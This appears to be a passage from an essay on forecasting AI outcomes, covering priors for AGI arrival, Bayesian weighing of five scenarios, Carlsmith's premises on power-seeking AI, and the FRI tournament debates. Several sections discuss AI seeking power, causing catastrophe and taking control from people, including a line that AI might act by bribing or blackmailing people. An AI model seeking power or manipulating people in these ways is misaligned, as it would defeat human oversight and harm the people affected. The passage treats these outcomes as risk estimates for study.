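The estimate has doubled from 4 to 8 percent because more attempts will fit into the same period. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1 percent increase in the most computing power anyone has used to develop a single AI system. That raised the central estimate to about 15 percent.

His overall forecast gives 30 percent of the initial weight to each of these three definitions and 10 percent to the possibility that AGI is impossible. This gives an 8 percent chance of AGI by 2036 (range 1 to 18 percent) and a 20 percent chance by 2100 (range 5 to 35 percent). The ends of these ranges come from combining several cautious choices or several bold ones. At the low end, for example, *p* is 1/1000, there is a 20 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and computing power is left out.

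### What has happened since 2021

Davidson also calculated that if 2025 passed without AGI, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 would fall from 8 percent to 4.6 percent, because there would have been more failures and fewer years would remain.

Yet by Todd's account, AI progress in these years exceeded almost everyone's expectations. The framework treats a year of enormous improvement in AI the same as a year of none, as long as neither ended with AGI. Davidson left out evidence of such progress on purpose, and he lists the omission as a weakness. He notes that for some people, the most important evidence is how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is approaching.

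One of his inputs also became outdated quickly. His conservative assumption for the version based on computing power was that the largest training run before 2036 would use $100 million worth of compute. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

The 4.6 percent is therefore a prior in the strict sense, the probability to assign before looking at what AI systems can do. Suppose the abilities of today's systems are 20 times as probable if AGI will arrive by 2036 as they are if it won't (the 20 is an invented figure). The odds of AGI by 2036 then rise from about 1:21 to nearly even. People who disagree about AGI today probably disagree much more about that likelihood ratio than about whether the prior should be 4 or 8 percent.

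### Objections to counting trials

Many critics reject the idea that a year of AI research is a "trial", because nobody makes a separate attempt to build AGI each year. Davidson replies that the division into years is only a convenience. If a forecaster sets *p* by asking how likely success is within, say, 100 years, then dividing the time into months or minutes gives practically the same forecast. This reply works when only the size of a trial changes, but it doesn't help a forecaster choose whether to measure trials in time, research or computing power. That choice moved Davidson's own estimate from 4 to 15 percent.

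Another objection is that the chance of success is not constant. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb, however long they tried, because they lacked the materials and the theory. By the late nineteenth century, several inventors were close to a practical bulb. A constant chance fits Thomas Edison's final search, in which his team tested thousands of plant fibres for a durable filament, but not the whole history of electric lighting.

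Davidson accepts that early success was much less likely than his basic model implies. He built other versions in which AGI requires several independent achievements, in any order or one after another. In these versions the yearly chance starts near zero, rises for some decades and then slowly falls. With the chance of success in the first 100 years held at 25 percent, requiring two achievements raises the estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 5.4 percent. Requiring a hundred raises it to 6.9 percent, so the assumption of a constant yearly chance affects the estimate less than it seems to.

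But these versions agree so closely only because they contain no information about how many achievements remain. Suppose we knew in 2020 that exactly three independent achievements were still missing, and applied Laplace's rule to each. Each would have a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2036, so the chance of all three arriving by then would be 0.8 percent. If only one were missing, the chance would be 20 percent. Even a rough idea of what remains to be done can therefore matter more than anything in the prior.

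Davidson argues that the method can give AGI a sizeable chance without doing the same for absurd events, such as an alchemist finding the philosopher's stone, because the inputs would be different. People searched for the stone for many centuries, hardly anyone is searching now, and experts think it impossible. This is a fair defence, but it means that the result depends almost entirely on the inputs. The forecaster has to know already that AGI is more plausible than alchemy and choose *p* accordingly, because the formula does not show it.

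### Estimating from how long something has lasted

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed an even simpler rule in 1993. If we come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 50 percent chance that we are in the second half and that it will last no longer from now than it has lasted so far. In general, something that has lasted *T* years has a *T*/(*T* + *t*) chance of lasting at least *t* more. Gott had visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old. Under his rule, it had a 75 percent chance of coming down within 24 years, and it fell after 20.

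After 70 years without AGI, Gott's rule gives a 12.5 percent chance that it arrives within the next ten. Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer because it becomes Gott's when the trials are very short. For our species, Gott's rule gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of extinction in the next century, which is the figure Ord started from.

The main objection is that we usually know something about how long such things last. Davidson gives the example of a building that has stood for a month. The rule gives even odds that it will be demolished within another month, but most buildings stand for decades. Its age becomes informative only once it has stood for much longer than we first expected. The assumption that we are asking at a random moment can also fail. People ask when AGI will arrive much more often during periods when AI systems are improving quickly.

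### When these priors help

In the formula 1/(1/*p* + *n*/*v*), comparing *n*/*v* with 1/*p* shows how much the record of failures affects the forecast. If *n*/*v* is much larger, the failures mostly determine the forecast, and people who started with different assumptions will end up close together. After 10,000 failures, with one virtual success, it hardly matters whether someone began at 1/2 or 1/300. The forecast stays close to the starting assumption when *n*/*v* is much smaller than 1/*p*. With Davidson's preferred inputs and yearly trials, the record would count for as much as the assumption only after 300 years of failed AI research, in the mid-2250s.

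Even a short record can help expose an inconsistency. Someone who gives AGI a 1 percent chance of arriving in 2026–2035, based only on the 70 failures, is using a *p* of about 1/900. The same *p* would have given the scientists at Dartmouth only about a 10 percent chance of success within a century. Anyone who finds that too pessimistic has a reason to raise the forecast.

The method suits questions where a forecaster can't measure progress or estimate a likely completion date. Davidson suggests that it could also give a starting point for political questions, such as when the United States might stop being the strongest power. It is a poor choice when there is a trend to extend, such as the number of transistors on a chip, or when an event would give years of warning. For example, a forecaster can rule out a large city on Mars next year without Laplace's rule, because there would already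 be signs of it.

The formula offers little help with the five scenarios, because they describe what happens after AI can do all cognitive work. The world economy has gone 75 years since 1950 without growing by 15 percent in a year, but none of those years had such AI, so none of them counts as a trial. The same is true of every year in which AI did not take control from people. With *n* equal to zero, the formula returns *p*. Laplace's rule would then give each of the five scenarios 50 percent, for a total of 250 percent. Scaling these down to total 100 percent gives 20 percent each, the same shares that indifference gave at the start.

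## Weighing the scenarios against one another

Indifference gives each of the five scenarios for highly capable AI the same prior, but few forecasters would keep the priors equal. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster assigns 20 percent to A (explosive growth), 40 to B (ordinary growth), 10 to C (strict international limits), 10 to D (people lose control) and 20 to E, the catch-all. She favours B because rich economies have grown steadily for 150 years. She now needs a way to apply new evidence without simply repeating her first impressions.

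### How strongly each scenario predicted the evidence

If spending on data centres and robot factories triples in the first year after such AI arrives, the forecaster should ask how probable that boom would be under each scenario. Her prior already accounts for how odd each scenario sounds, so if she marks one down for strangeness again at this stage, she counts the same doubt twice.

Her answers are also invented. She gives the boom a probability of 0.5 under A, because output can hardly grow by 15 percent a year unless someone builds the machines first, though the building might start later. She gives it 0.15 under B, because bottlenecks would put off most investors, but investors sometimes invest heavily in technologies that disappoint. She gives it 0.1 under C, because governments moving towards strict limits would probably slow construction, and 0.4 under D, because people are more likely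 to lose control of systems they have installed everywhere in a hurry. She guesses 0.2 under E.

She multiplies each prior by the matching likelihood, then divides by the total of the products, which is 0.25.

| Scenario | Prior | Probability of the boom | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: explosive growth | 20% | 0.5 | 0.10 | 40% |
| B: ordinary growth | 40% | 0.15 | 0.06 | 24% |
| C: strict limits | 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 4% |
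| D: loss of control | 10% | 0.4 | 0.04 | 16% |
| E: something else | 20% | 0.2 | 0.04 | 16% |

The total, 0.25, is also the probability she would have given the boom in advance. Any scenario that made the boom more likely than that becomes more probable, so D rises even though the boom was more likely under A than under D. C loses more than half its probability, although it is consistent with a boom.

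To compare two scenarios, she needs only their likelihood ratio. The boom is about 3.3 times as probable under A as under B (0.5/0.15). Her prior odds for A against B were 1 to 2, so the new odds are 5 to 3 in favour of A.

A second piece of evidence should get its own ratio only if it adds new information. Suppose she hears next that orders for power stations have also tripled. New data centres need electricity, so the orders would follow from the boom under either scenario. Multiplying by 3.3 again would raise the odds above 5 to 1 without good reason.

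### What "something else" predicts

The weakest number in the table is the 0.2 for the catch-all. If the forecaster raises it to 0.5, A and E tie at about 32 percent and D falls from 16 to 13. Raising it from 0 to 1 lowers A's posterior from 48 percent to 24 and D's from 19 to 10.

She can guess how likely the boom is under the parts of E she has thought of. A world war would probably prevent it, for example, while growth just below the threshold for A would probably come with one. But nothing determines that probability for the futures nobody has described.

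Mayo's *G.A. Barnard* (2014) reprints part of a discussion among statisticians, published in 1962, about adding a catch-all to a list of hypotheses. Leonard Savage held that anyone can complete such a list by adding "something else". George Barnard asked what the chance is that a penny comes up heads given "something else", and answered that we do not know. Savage conceded that such likelihoods are vague, but thought the method workable as long as one can say in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable, which a forecaster who has given it 20 percent can't say.

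Dennis Lindley treated every posterior as conditional on the hypotheses people had suggested so far, and was willing to add a new one if somebody thought of it. Barnard objected that probabilities conditional on different lists of hypotheses are not comparable. E. S. Pearson remarked that people know at the start that the probabilities are conditional but have forgotten it by the time they reach the answer.

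In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) show how the catch-all can contain a hypothesis that explains the evidence better than any of those listed. A food inspector tests five dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of infection if the kitchen takes the proper precautions and a 20 percent chance if it does not. All five test positive. If she began with equal priors, the careless kitchen is now more than three million times as probable as the careful one. But even in a careless kitchen, five positives have a probability of only about 1 in 3,000, so she considers a third possibility, that the test strips were contaminated, which would make five positives certain. If she had given contamination a prior of only 1 percent (a figure added here), its probability would now be about 98 percent.

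Wenmackers and Romeijn propose that a forecaster who thinks of a new hypothesis should take its probability out of the catch-all and leave the ratios between the old hypotheses unchanged. The inspector was right that carelessness is millions of times more probable than care, and she can keep that ratio. The ratio of A to B stays at 5 to 3 whatever likelihood the forecaster gives E, so the forecaster can state it with more confidence than any of the percentages in the table.

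The inspector's surprise is also a warning sign. If the evidence was very improbable under every scenario on a list, the list is probably missing a scenario.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Some forecasters estimate a scenario's probability by breaking it into steps and multiplying the probabilities of the steps. The best-known example for AI is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report by Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith sets out six premises about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. He defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures humanity could realistically reach.

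In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment had superforecasters rate the same premises, with funding from Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power | 65% | 80% |
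| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that would | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
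| Product | about 5% | about 0.2% |

In this breakdown, the superforecasters thought dangerous systems more likely than Carlsmith did (their first three numbers multiply to 42 percent, his to 21 percent). But they thought such systems far less likely to cause a catastrophe (their last three numbers multiply to 0.5 percent, his to 25 percent). Part of that gap concerns values, because the final premise is about how bad it would be for humanity to lose power to AI.

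Scenario D needs only the first five premises and assumes capable AI, which leaves premises two to five. Their probabilities multiply to about 8 percent on Carlsmith's numbers and 0.7 percent on the superforecasters', though both figures cover a longer period than D's twenty years and set a lower threshold for the AI's capabilities. The illustrative prior of 10 percent for D is therefore close to Carlsmith's 2021 estimate and about fifteen times the superforecasters'.

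Carlsmith called his numbers unstable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, their product ranged from about 1 to 40 percent, and his best guess varied between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The superforecasters' ratings the next year did not change his estimate much.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying the probabilities of six uncertain steps already accounts for the uncertainty that makes many people distrust the conclusion, and some critics think it makes the result much too small. Yudkowsky's *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* cites an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages Trump had to pass and gave each a 50 percent chance. After Trump had passed the first four,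 Silver's numbers implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Trump won the nomination.

The main error, in Yudkowsky's view, is failing to update on the earlier steps. A small model shows how large it can be. Suppose there was a 50 percent chance that Trump's support was solid, in which case he had a 90 percent chance at each stage, and a 50 percent chance that it was soft, in which case he had 10 percent. Each stage then has a 50 percent chance when considered separately. Six independent stages would give 1.6 percent, but this model gives

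0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

After four wins, his support is almost certainly solid, and he has an 81 percent chance of passing the last two stages. A forecaster who imagines those wins in advance should reach the same figure, but Yudkowsky thinks an imagined surprise rarely changes people's minds as much as a real one.

He identifies two more errors. People leave out other routes to the same outcome, so some of the listed steps may not be necessary. They also avoid extreme probabilities. If each of ten steps really has a 98 percent chance given the steps before it, all ten will happen 82 percent of the time. Someone who is uncomfortable going above 90 percent, and so gives each step 90, will estimate 35 percent.

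Yudkowsky's most extreme example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps and that one route really was much more likely than the rest. He wanted to see more cases of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. One reader agreed with Yudkowsky about the first error. Kaufman gave only about a 3 percent chance that a patient would be successfully frozen and kept frozen. If that happened, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would improve the odds of nearly every later step.

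Carlsmith knew of the objection and tested his estimate against it. A version with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 percent, also comes to about 5 percent. So does a version framed around how things might go well at each step. The number of steps therefore doesn't seem to explain his result, though the agreement is weaker evidence because he admitted that he was used to his original numbers by then. He also treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false. In the discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he defends the method by arguing that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires.

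The superforecasters' answers are harder to interpret. When asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, they gave 1 percent, five times the product of their ratings. They may have made the errors that Yudkowsky describes. But the ratings are medians, and multiplying medians can mislead even if every forecaster is consistent. Suppose three people rate two premises. The first gives 10 and 90 percent, the second 90 and 10 percent, and the third 10 and 10 percent. Their products are 9, 9 and 1 percent, so the median product is 9 percent. But the median rating for each premise is 10 percent, and multiplying those medians gives 1 percent.

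*Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* raises a different objection to how Carlsmith broke up the problem. It argues that forecasters should ask what it would take to reach a state in which catastrophe is very unlikely, instead of what has to go wrong. It compares this with Nate Soares's view that the danger may come by any of several routes. If safety requires four things to go right, and each has a 70 percent chance (an invented figure) given that the earlier ones did, the chance of reaching safety is only about 24 percent.

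*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that this approach invites the opposite error. Suppose ten independent routes to disaster each have a 1 percent chance, for a total of about 10 percent. Someone who is reluctant to go as low as 1 percent and gives each route 7 percent will get a total of 52 percent. The political experts who imagined many ways for Canada to break up made a similar mistake.

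Neither way of dividing the problem is neutral, but a forecaster can use both. The probability of catastrophe from one and the probability of avoiding it from the other should add up to 100 percent. If they are 5 percent and 24 percent, at least one set of numbers is badly wrong, and she can check the steps to find the error.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

Even careful multiplication gives the right answer only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider reports that put the chance of some disaster at one in a billion. Such a report gives the probability of disaster *if its argument is correct*. With X for the disaster and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is

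P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, but the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 percent if it is flawed (all three numbers are illustrative). The first term is about one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/100, so the total is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the original estimate. Almost all of this risk comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

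A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is low for published research. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1 to 2 percent of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right.

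Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is over a million times the calculated risk.

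The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the safety analysis. The analysis relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. After correcting for this, they put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, though nobody could have known the flaw was harmless until it was found.

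A conclusion is less likely to be wrong when several independent arguments support it. A 2008 safety study of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider gave three reasons to think they would be safe: they should evaporate, they should be unable to shed their electric charge if they didn't evaporate, and any dangerous kind would already have destroyed dense stars that still exist. If each argument had a 1 percent chance of failing, and the failures were unrelated, all three would fail together one time in a million. Arguments that share a theory or an author can fail together much more often.

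The correction lowers very high estimates for the same reason that it raises very low ones. Suppose an argument gives a 99 percent chance that AI will destroy humanity, has a 20 percent chance of being flawed, and leaves a 10 percent risk if it is. The total is

0.99 × 0.8 + 0.10 × 0.2 ≈ 81%

The chance of survival has risen from 1 percent to 19 percent. Estimates in the middle change very little. For example, if there were a 30 percent chance that Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate rested on a bad argument, and the risk in that case were 3 percent, the corrected estimate would be 4.4 percent.

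The hardest number to supply is P(X|not A), the risk if the argument fails. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it is for the Large Hadron Collider. This risk is effectively the probability a forecaster would give without the argument, and for AI there is no base rate from which to estimate it. Freitas-Groff's priors on extinction ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. If an argument that AI poses a one-in-a-billion risk had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total risk would be about 1 in 10 million using the lowest prior and 1 in 6,000 using the highest. The choice of prior matters less for an argument that AI is 99 percent likely to kill everyone. Even if that argument had a 50 percent chance of being flawed, the total would lie between 50 and 58 percent.

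One objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that when no plausible mechanism connects an action to a disaster, not acting is just as likely to cause it, and the two risks cancel. A forecaster weighing scenarios should therefore never set a likelihood to zero, just as she should never set a prior to zero. If she calculates that a building boom is impossible under strict limits, she should still allow for a mistake in the calculation.

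### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

When two scenarios predict the evidence equally well, many people follow Occam's razor and prefer the simpler one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Simplicity* distinguishes having few, concise basic principles from assuming few kinds of things, and the two can favour different scenarios. Scenario A needs fewer principles because it doesn't have to explain what holds growth back, but it assumes a new kind of economy, which B does not.

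In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff defined simplicity exactly by treating each hypothesis as a computer program that generates the data, and halving its prior weight for every extra bit of length. A program ten bits longer than its rival starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. But a program's length depends on the programming language. The length of an ordinary description likewise depends on vocabulary, since anyone can invent a single word for a complicated idea. "The AI takes over" is short because English already has a phrase for seizing power, so its length is a poor guide to how many separate things would have to happen.

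Economic growth is a good test of how much this matters. Steady and explosive growth each have a simple equation:

growth rate = *g*

growth rate = *a* × output

The first equation gives the same percentage growth every year. In the second, percentage growth rises without limit as the economy gets larger. Each has one constant, and the second is longer by only one multiplication. The second would be shorter in a language that used "growth rate divided by output" as its basic quantity.

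Defenders of Solomonoff's method think the problem fades with enough data. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the choice of language matters only for short records, and that a forecaster can lengthen any record by putting all existing scientific knowledge in front of it. This answer is reasonable for most of science but less reassuring for the five scenarios, because existing knowledge includes no observations from a year in which AI could do every kind of cognitive work.

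No computer can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, so its defenders point to approximations that a computer can run. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) notes that these approximations do not behave like the original in the long run, so a defender who relies on them cannot also promise that differences between languages will disappear. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether simplicity is what makes the method good. It attributes the method's strength to its reliability across all the possibilities it covers, and finds it unclear what Occam's razor adds.

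Simplicity can't break the tie between A and E at 32 percent, because E, the catch-all, has no description to measure. But it could change the order of A and B. If the forecaster thought B simple enough to deserve twice the weight, the odds of A over B would fall from 5:3 to 5:6. She should first check whether B's simplicity was already part of why she gave it a prior of 40 percent.

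## Weighing superforecasters against AI experts

A forecaster who is unsure of her own priors might adopt someone else's. For AI, she could turn to superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy, or to domain experts, who know the subject. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose researchers include Philip Tetlock, included both groups in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger.

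### The 2022 tournament

In a tournament from June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered dozens of questions about nuclear weapons, engineered diseases, AI and other risks. Over four stages, participants discussed the questions in teams and revised their forecasts and written reasons. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, for questions about the years after 2030 they rewarded participants for predicting what others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also offered prizes for persuasive reasons.

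FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the medians for all causes combined, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives the medians for AI. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10 percent of humanity, and extinction includes the population falling below 5,000.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
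| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The experts in the first two rows are AI specialists, and those in the last two come from all the fields in the tournament. The AI specialists thought extinction by AI about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did.

Only a small part of this gap comes from different views about when advanced AI will arrive. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to suppose that AGI exists by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. The experts' median was still six times higher than the superforecasters'.

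Months of argument changed few minds, even though participants could earn money by persuading others. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think participants more likely looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, because they wouldn't be around to face embarrassment if a forecast for 2100 proved wrong. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried others were.

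The overestimate suggests that these people had spent too much time with others who agreed with them. But that need not be the reason for their extreme long-range forecasts. Someone who expects AI to become dangerous only once it surpasses people would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

The way a question is asked can greatly change estimates of small probabilities like these, as a survey of the public run alongside the tournament showed. The median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent when the organisers asked for a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they asked for odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. The effect was probably smaller for superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities, but nobody measured it in either group.

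### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

FRI tried again in April and May 2023 with a smaller group and much more discussion. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 "sceptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, who had put the risk of extinction by AI below 1 percent in the tournament. They also recruited 11 "concerned" participants whom they expected to put the risk of an existential catastrophe above 10 percent. These were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

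The two sides debated online and made forecasts for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view. The sceptics read Karnofsky's essays on why this may be the most important century and questioned specialists from organisations such as DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

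The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, left fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
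| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small changes in forecasts had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them said this was because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered them.

The final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, but the organisers had picked people for their extreme views, so this gap doesn't show how far apart typical superforecasters and typical AI experts are. The eightfold gap in the tournament is a better guide. The collaboration is more useful for finding out why people at the two ends disagree.

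The definition also leaves out many futures that belong in scenario D, in which people permanently lose control of AI. If AI systems ran the world but left a billion people alive and prosperous, people would still have lost control, but the outcome would not count as a catastrophe under this definition. One concerned participant lowered their forecast of catastrophe for this reason, moving some of the probability to takeover.

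### Did they misunderstand each other?

Critics of the 2022 tournament suggested that the superforecasters never properly engaged with the arguments for AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues tested this by asking each side to list the other's best arguments. The concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that many unprecedented things would have to go wrong and that killing everyone is hard. The sceptics correctly reported the worry that nobody knows how to make a very capable AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend, and that competition may make developers careless. The researchers count this as moderate evidence that the two sides did not misunderstand each other.

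The concerned group's list began with the claim that humanity's *survival* requires many things to go right. A reader of FRI's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics left this claim out when they described the concerned group's case. The sceptics could repeat the particular reasons for thinking AI dangerous, but perhaps had not grasped that the concerned group saw disaster as the normal outcome and safety as the one that needed explaining.

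### The next few years and the next thousand

The two sides also disagreed about the near future, but their differences on any single question due to be settled by 2030 could explain no more than about 5 to 10 percent of their disagreement about 2100.

Both groups expected powerful AI to arrive this century, so their views of the more distant future were closer than the main question suggests. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 someone would develop AI that outperforms people at cognitive work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields.

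The two sides also gave similar probabilities that AI would do serious harm in the next thousand years, but they expected the harm at very different times. Serious harm meant extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10, caused either by AI or by people misusing it.

| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
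| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

(These are medians, so the first three rows need not add up to the last.)

The agreement in the last row comes partly from grouping very different outcomes together. The medians for AI deliberately causing human extinction by 2100 were 0.02 percent and 12 percent. The medians for more than 60 percent of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100 were 1 percent and 32 percent, so the possibility of survivors in remote places doesn't explain much of the gap.

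The two sides differed most clearly on when AI would displace people as the main force shaping the future. The question defined this as AI having at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median forecast was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

The sceptics thus expected centuries to pass between AI that outperforms people in nearly every field and AI that runs the world. They thought the last 5 percent of tasks might be the important ones, as with self-driving cars, which could handle most roads many years before they could handle the rest. AI also needs some way to act in the physical world, and robots might lag far behind software. Finally, governments or high costs might keep powerful AI out of wide use. The median sceptic put the chance of this by 2100 at 20 percent, while the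 median concerned participant put it at 4 percent.

Concerned participants replied that an AI could act through computer systems or by bribing or blackmailing people. They also expected human-level AI to speed up AI research, so that better AI would soon follow.

This disagreement affects the choice between scenario A (explosive growth) and scenario B (ordinary growth). The concerned group gave a median 43 percent chance that world output would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2070. The sceptics gave 2 percent, and their highest estimate (11.2 percent) was below the concerned group's lowest (15 percent).

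Ten of the 22 participants said such growth would raise their estimate of the risk from AI, eight said it would lower it, and four said it would make no difference. One concerned participant argued that an economy growing that fast would show that people had learned to control very capable AI. Others thought it would show that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Well-informed people therefore disagree about whether a boom is evidence for scenario D.

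### Two defaults

Both sides accept that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that part of the dispute is over which claims are extraordinary, rather than over AI itself. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. They note that humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years and that most predictions of sudden upheaval have failed. The concerned group would find it surprising if people went on thriving alongside something much cleverer, because a more intelligent species often drives others extinct when it arrives, as humans did to large mammals on most continents.

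These starting points also determined which probabilities each side multiplied. The sceptics multiplied the probabilities of the steps to disaster, while the concerned group multiplied those of the steps to safety. One concerned participant called these approaches "default-success" and "default-failure" reasoning. The resulting probabilities of disaster and safety should have added up to 100 percent, but they didn't.

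People who start from different default probabilities can still disagree after seeing any amount of shared evidence. Suppose both sides see an alarming event and agree that it is 10 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't (an invented figure). The median sceptic goes from 0.12 to about 1.2 percent and the median concerned participant from 20 to about 71 percent, so the gap between them grows from about 20 percentage points to about 70. A sceptic would need a likelihood ratio of about 208 to get from 0.12 to 20 percent, and people who have read the same essays rarely give each other evidence that strong in a discussion.

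Both defaults are reference classes with weaknesses. The record of slow change contains no period in which something outperformed people at nearly all cognitive work. Since the sceptics expected such AI by 2100, they were applying the default of slow change to conditions it doesn't cover. They could reply that earlier technologies were also once new and still took decades to spread.

The extinction default relies heavily on the single case of humans, as Freitas-Groff's figures show. Mammoths also had no part in designing humans and could not test them first. One concerned participant lowered a forecast during the project after learning more about how often other species died out when humans arrived.

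### Why trust the superforecasters?

Superforecasters have shown that they can assign accurate probabilities to questions outside their fields, which hardly any AI expert has done. They are also practised at deciding how much of expert opinion to believe. The question is partly political and military, because an AI that tried to kill everyone would have to overcome governments and armies. Knowing how to train a neural network gives a person no special insight into how that struggle would go.

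There are also reasons to distrust the experts in these studies. People who think AI might kill everyone are more likely to become AI safety researchers, which partly explains the high level of concern in that profession. According to figures quoted by readers discussing FRI's announcement, 42 percent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that looks for the best ways to do good, and many of its members consider AI one of the greatest dangers. The dropout rate was 51 percent among the experts and 19 percent among the superforecasters. One reader guessed that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

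In the discussion of FRI's summary, another reader defended the concerned group's use of long theoretical arguments, because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point to the record. A critic replied that this explains the arguments' length but doesn't make them more reliable, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The critic also saw an argument's failure to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records as evidence against it, and added that the concerned have more at stake, because if they are right they are among the most important people in history. MacAskill had much the same worry about people who conclude that they live at the hinge of history.

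This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the sceptics' records qualify them to judge this question. The 11 sceptics had also been chosen because they held that view, so the fact that they still held it two months later is much weaker evidence than if people who started out undecided had reached it.

### Why trust the AI experts?

Because superforecasters have proved their skill mostly on short-range questions, they may have learned habits that work only in stable periods.

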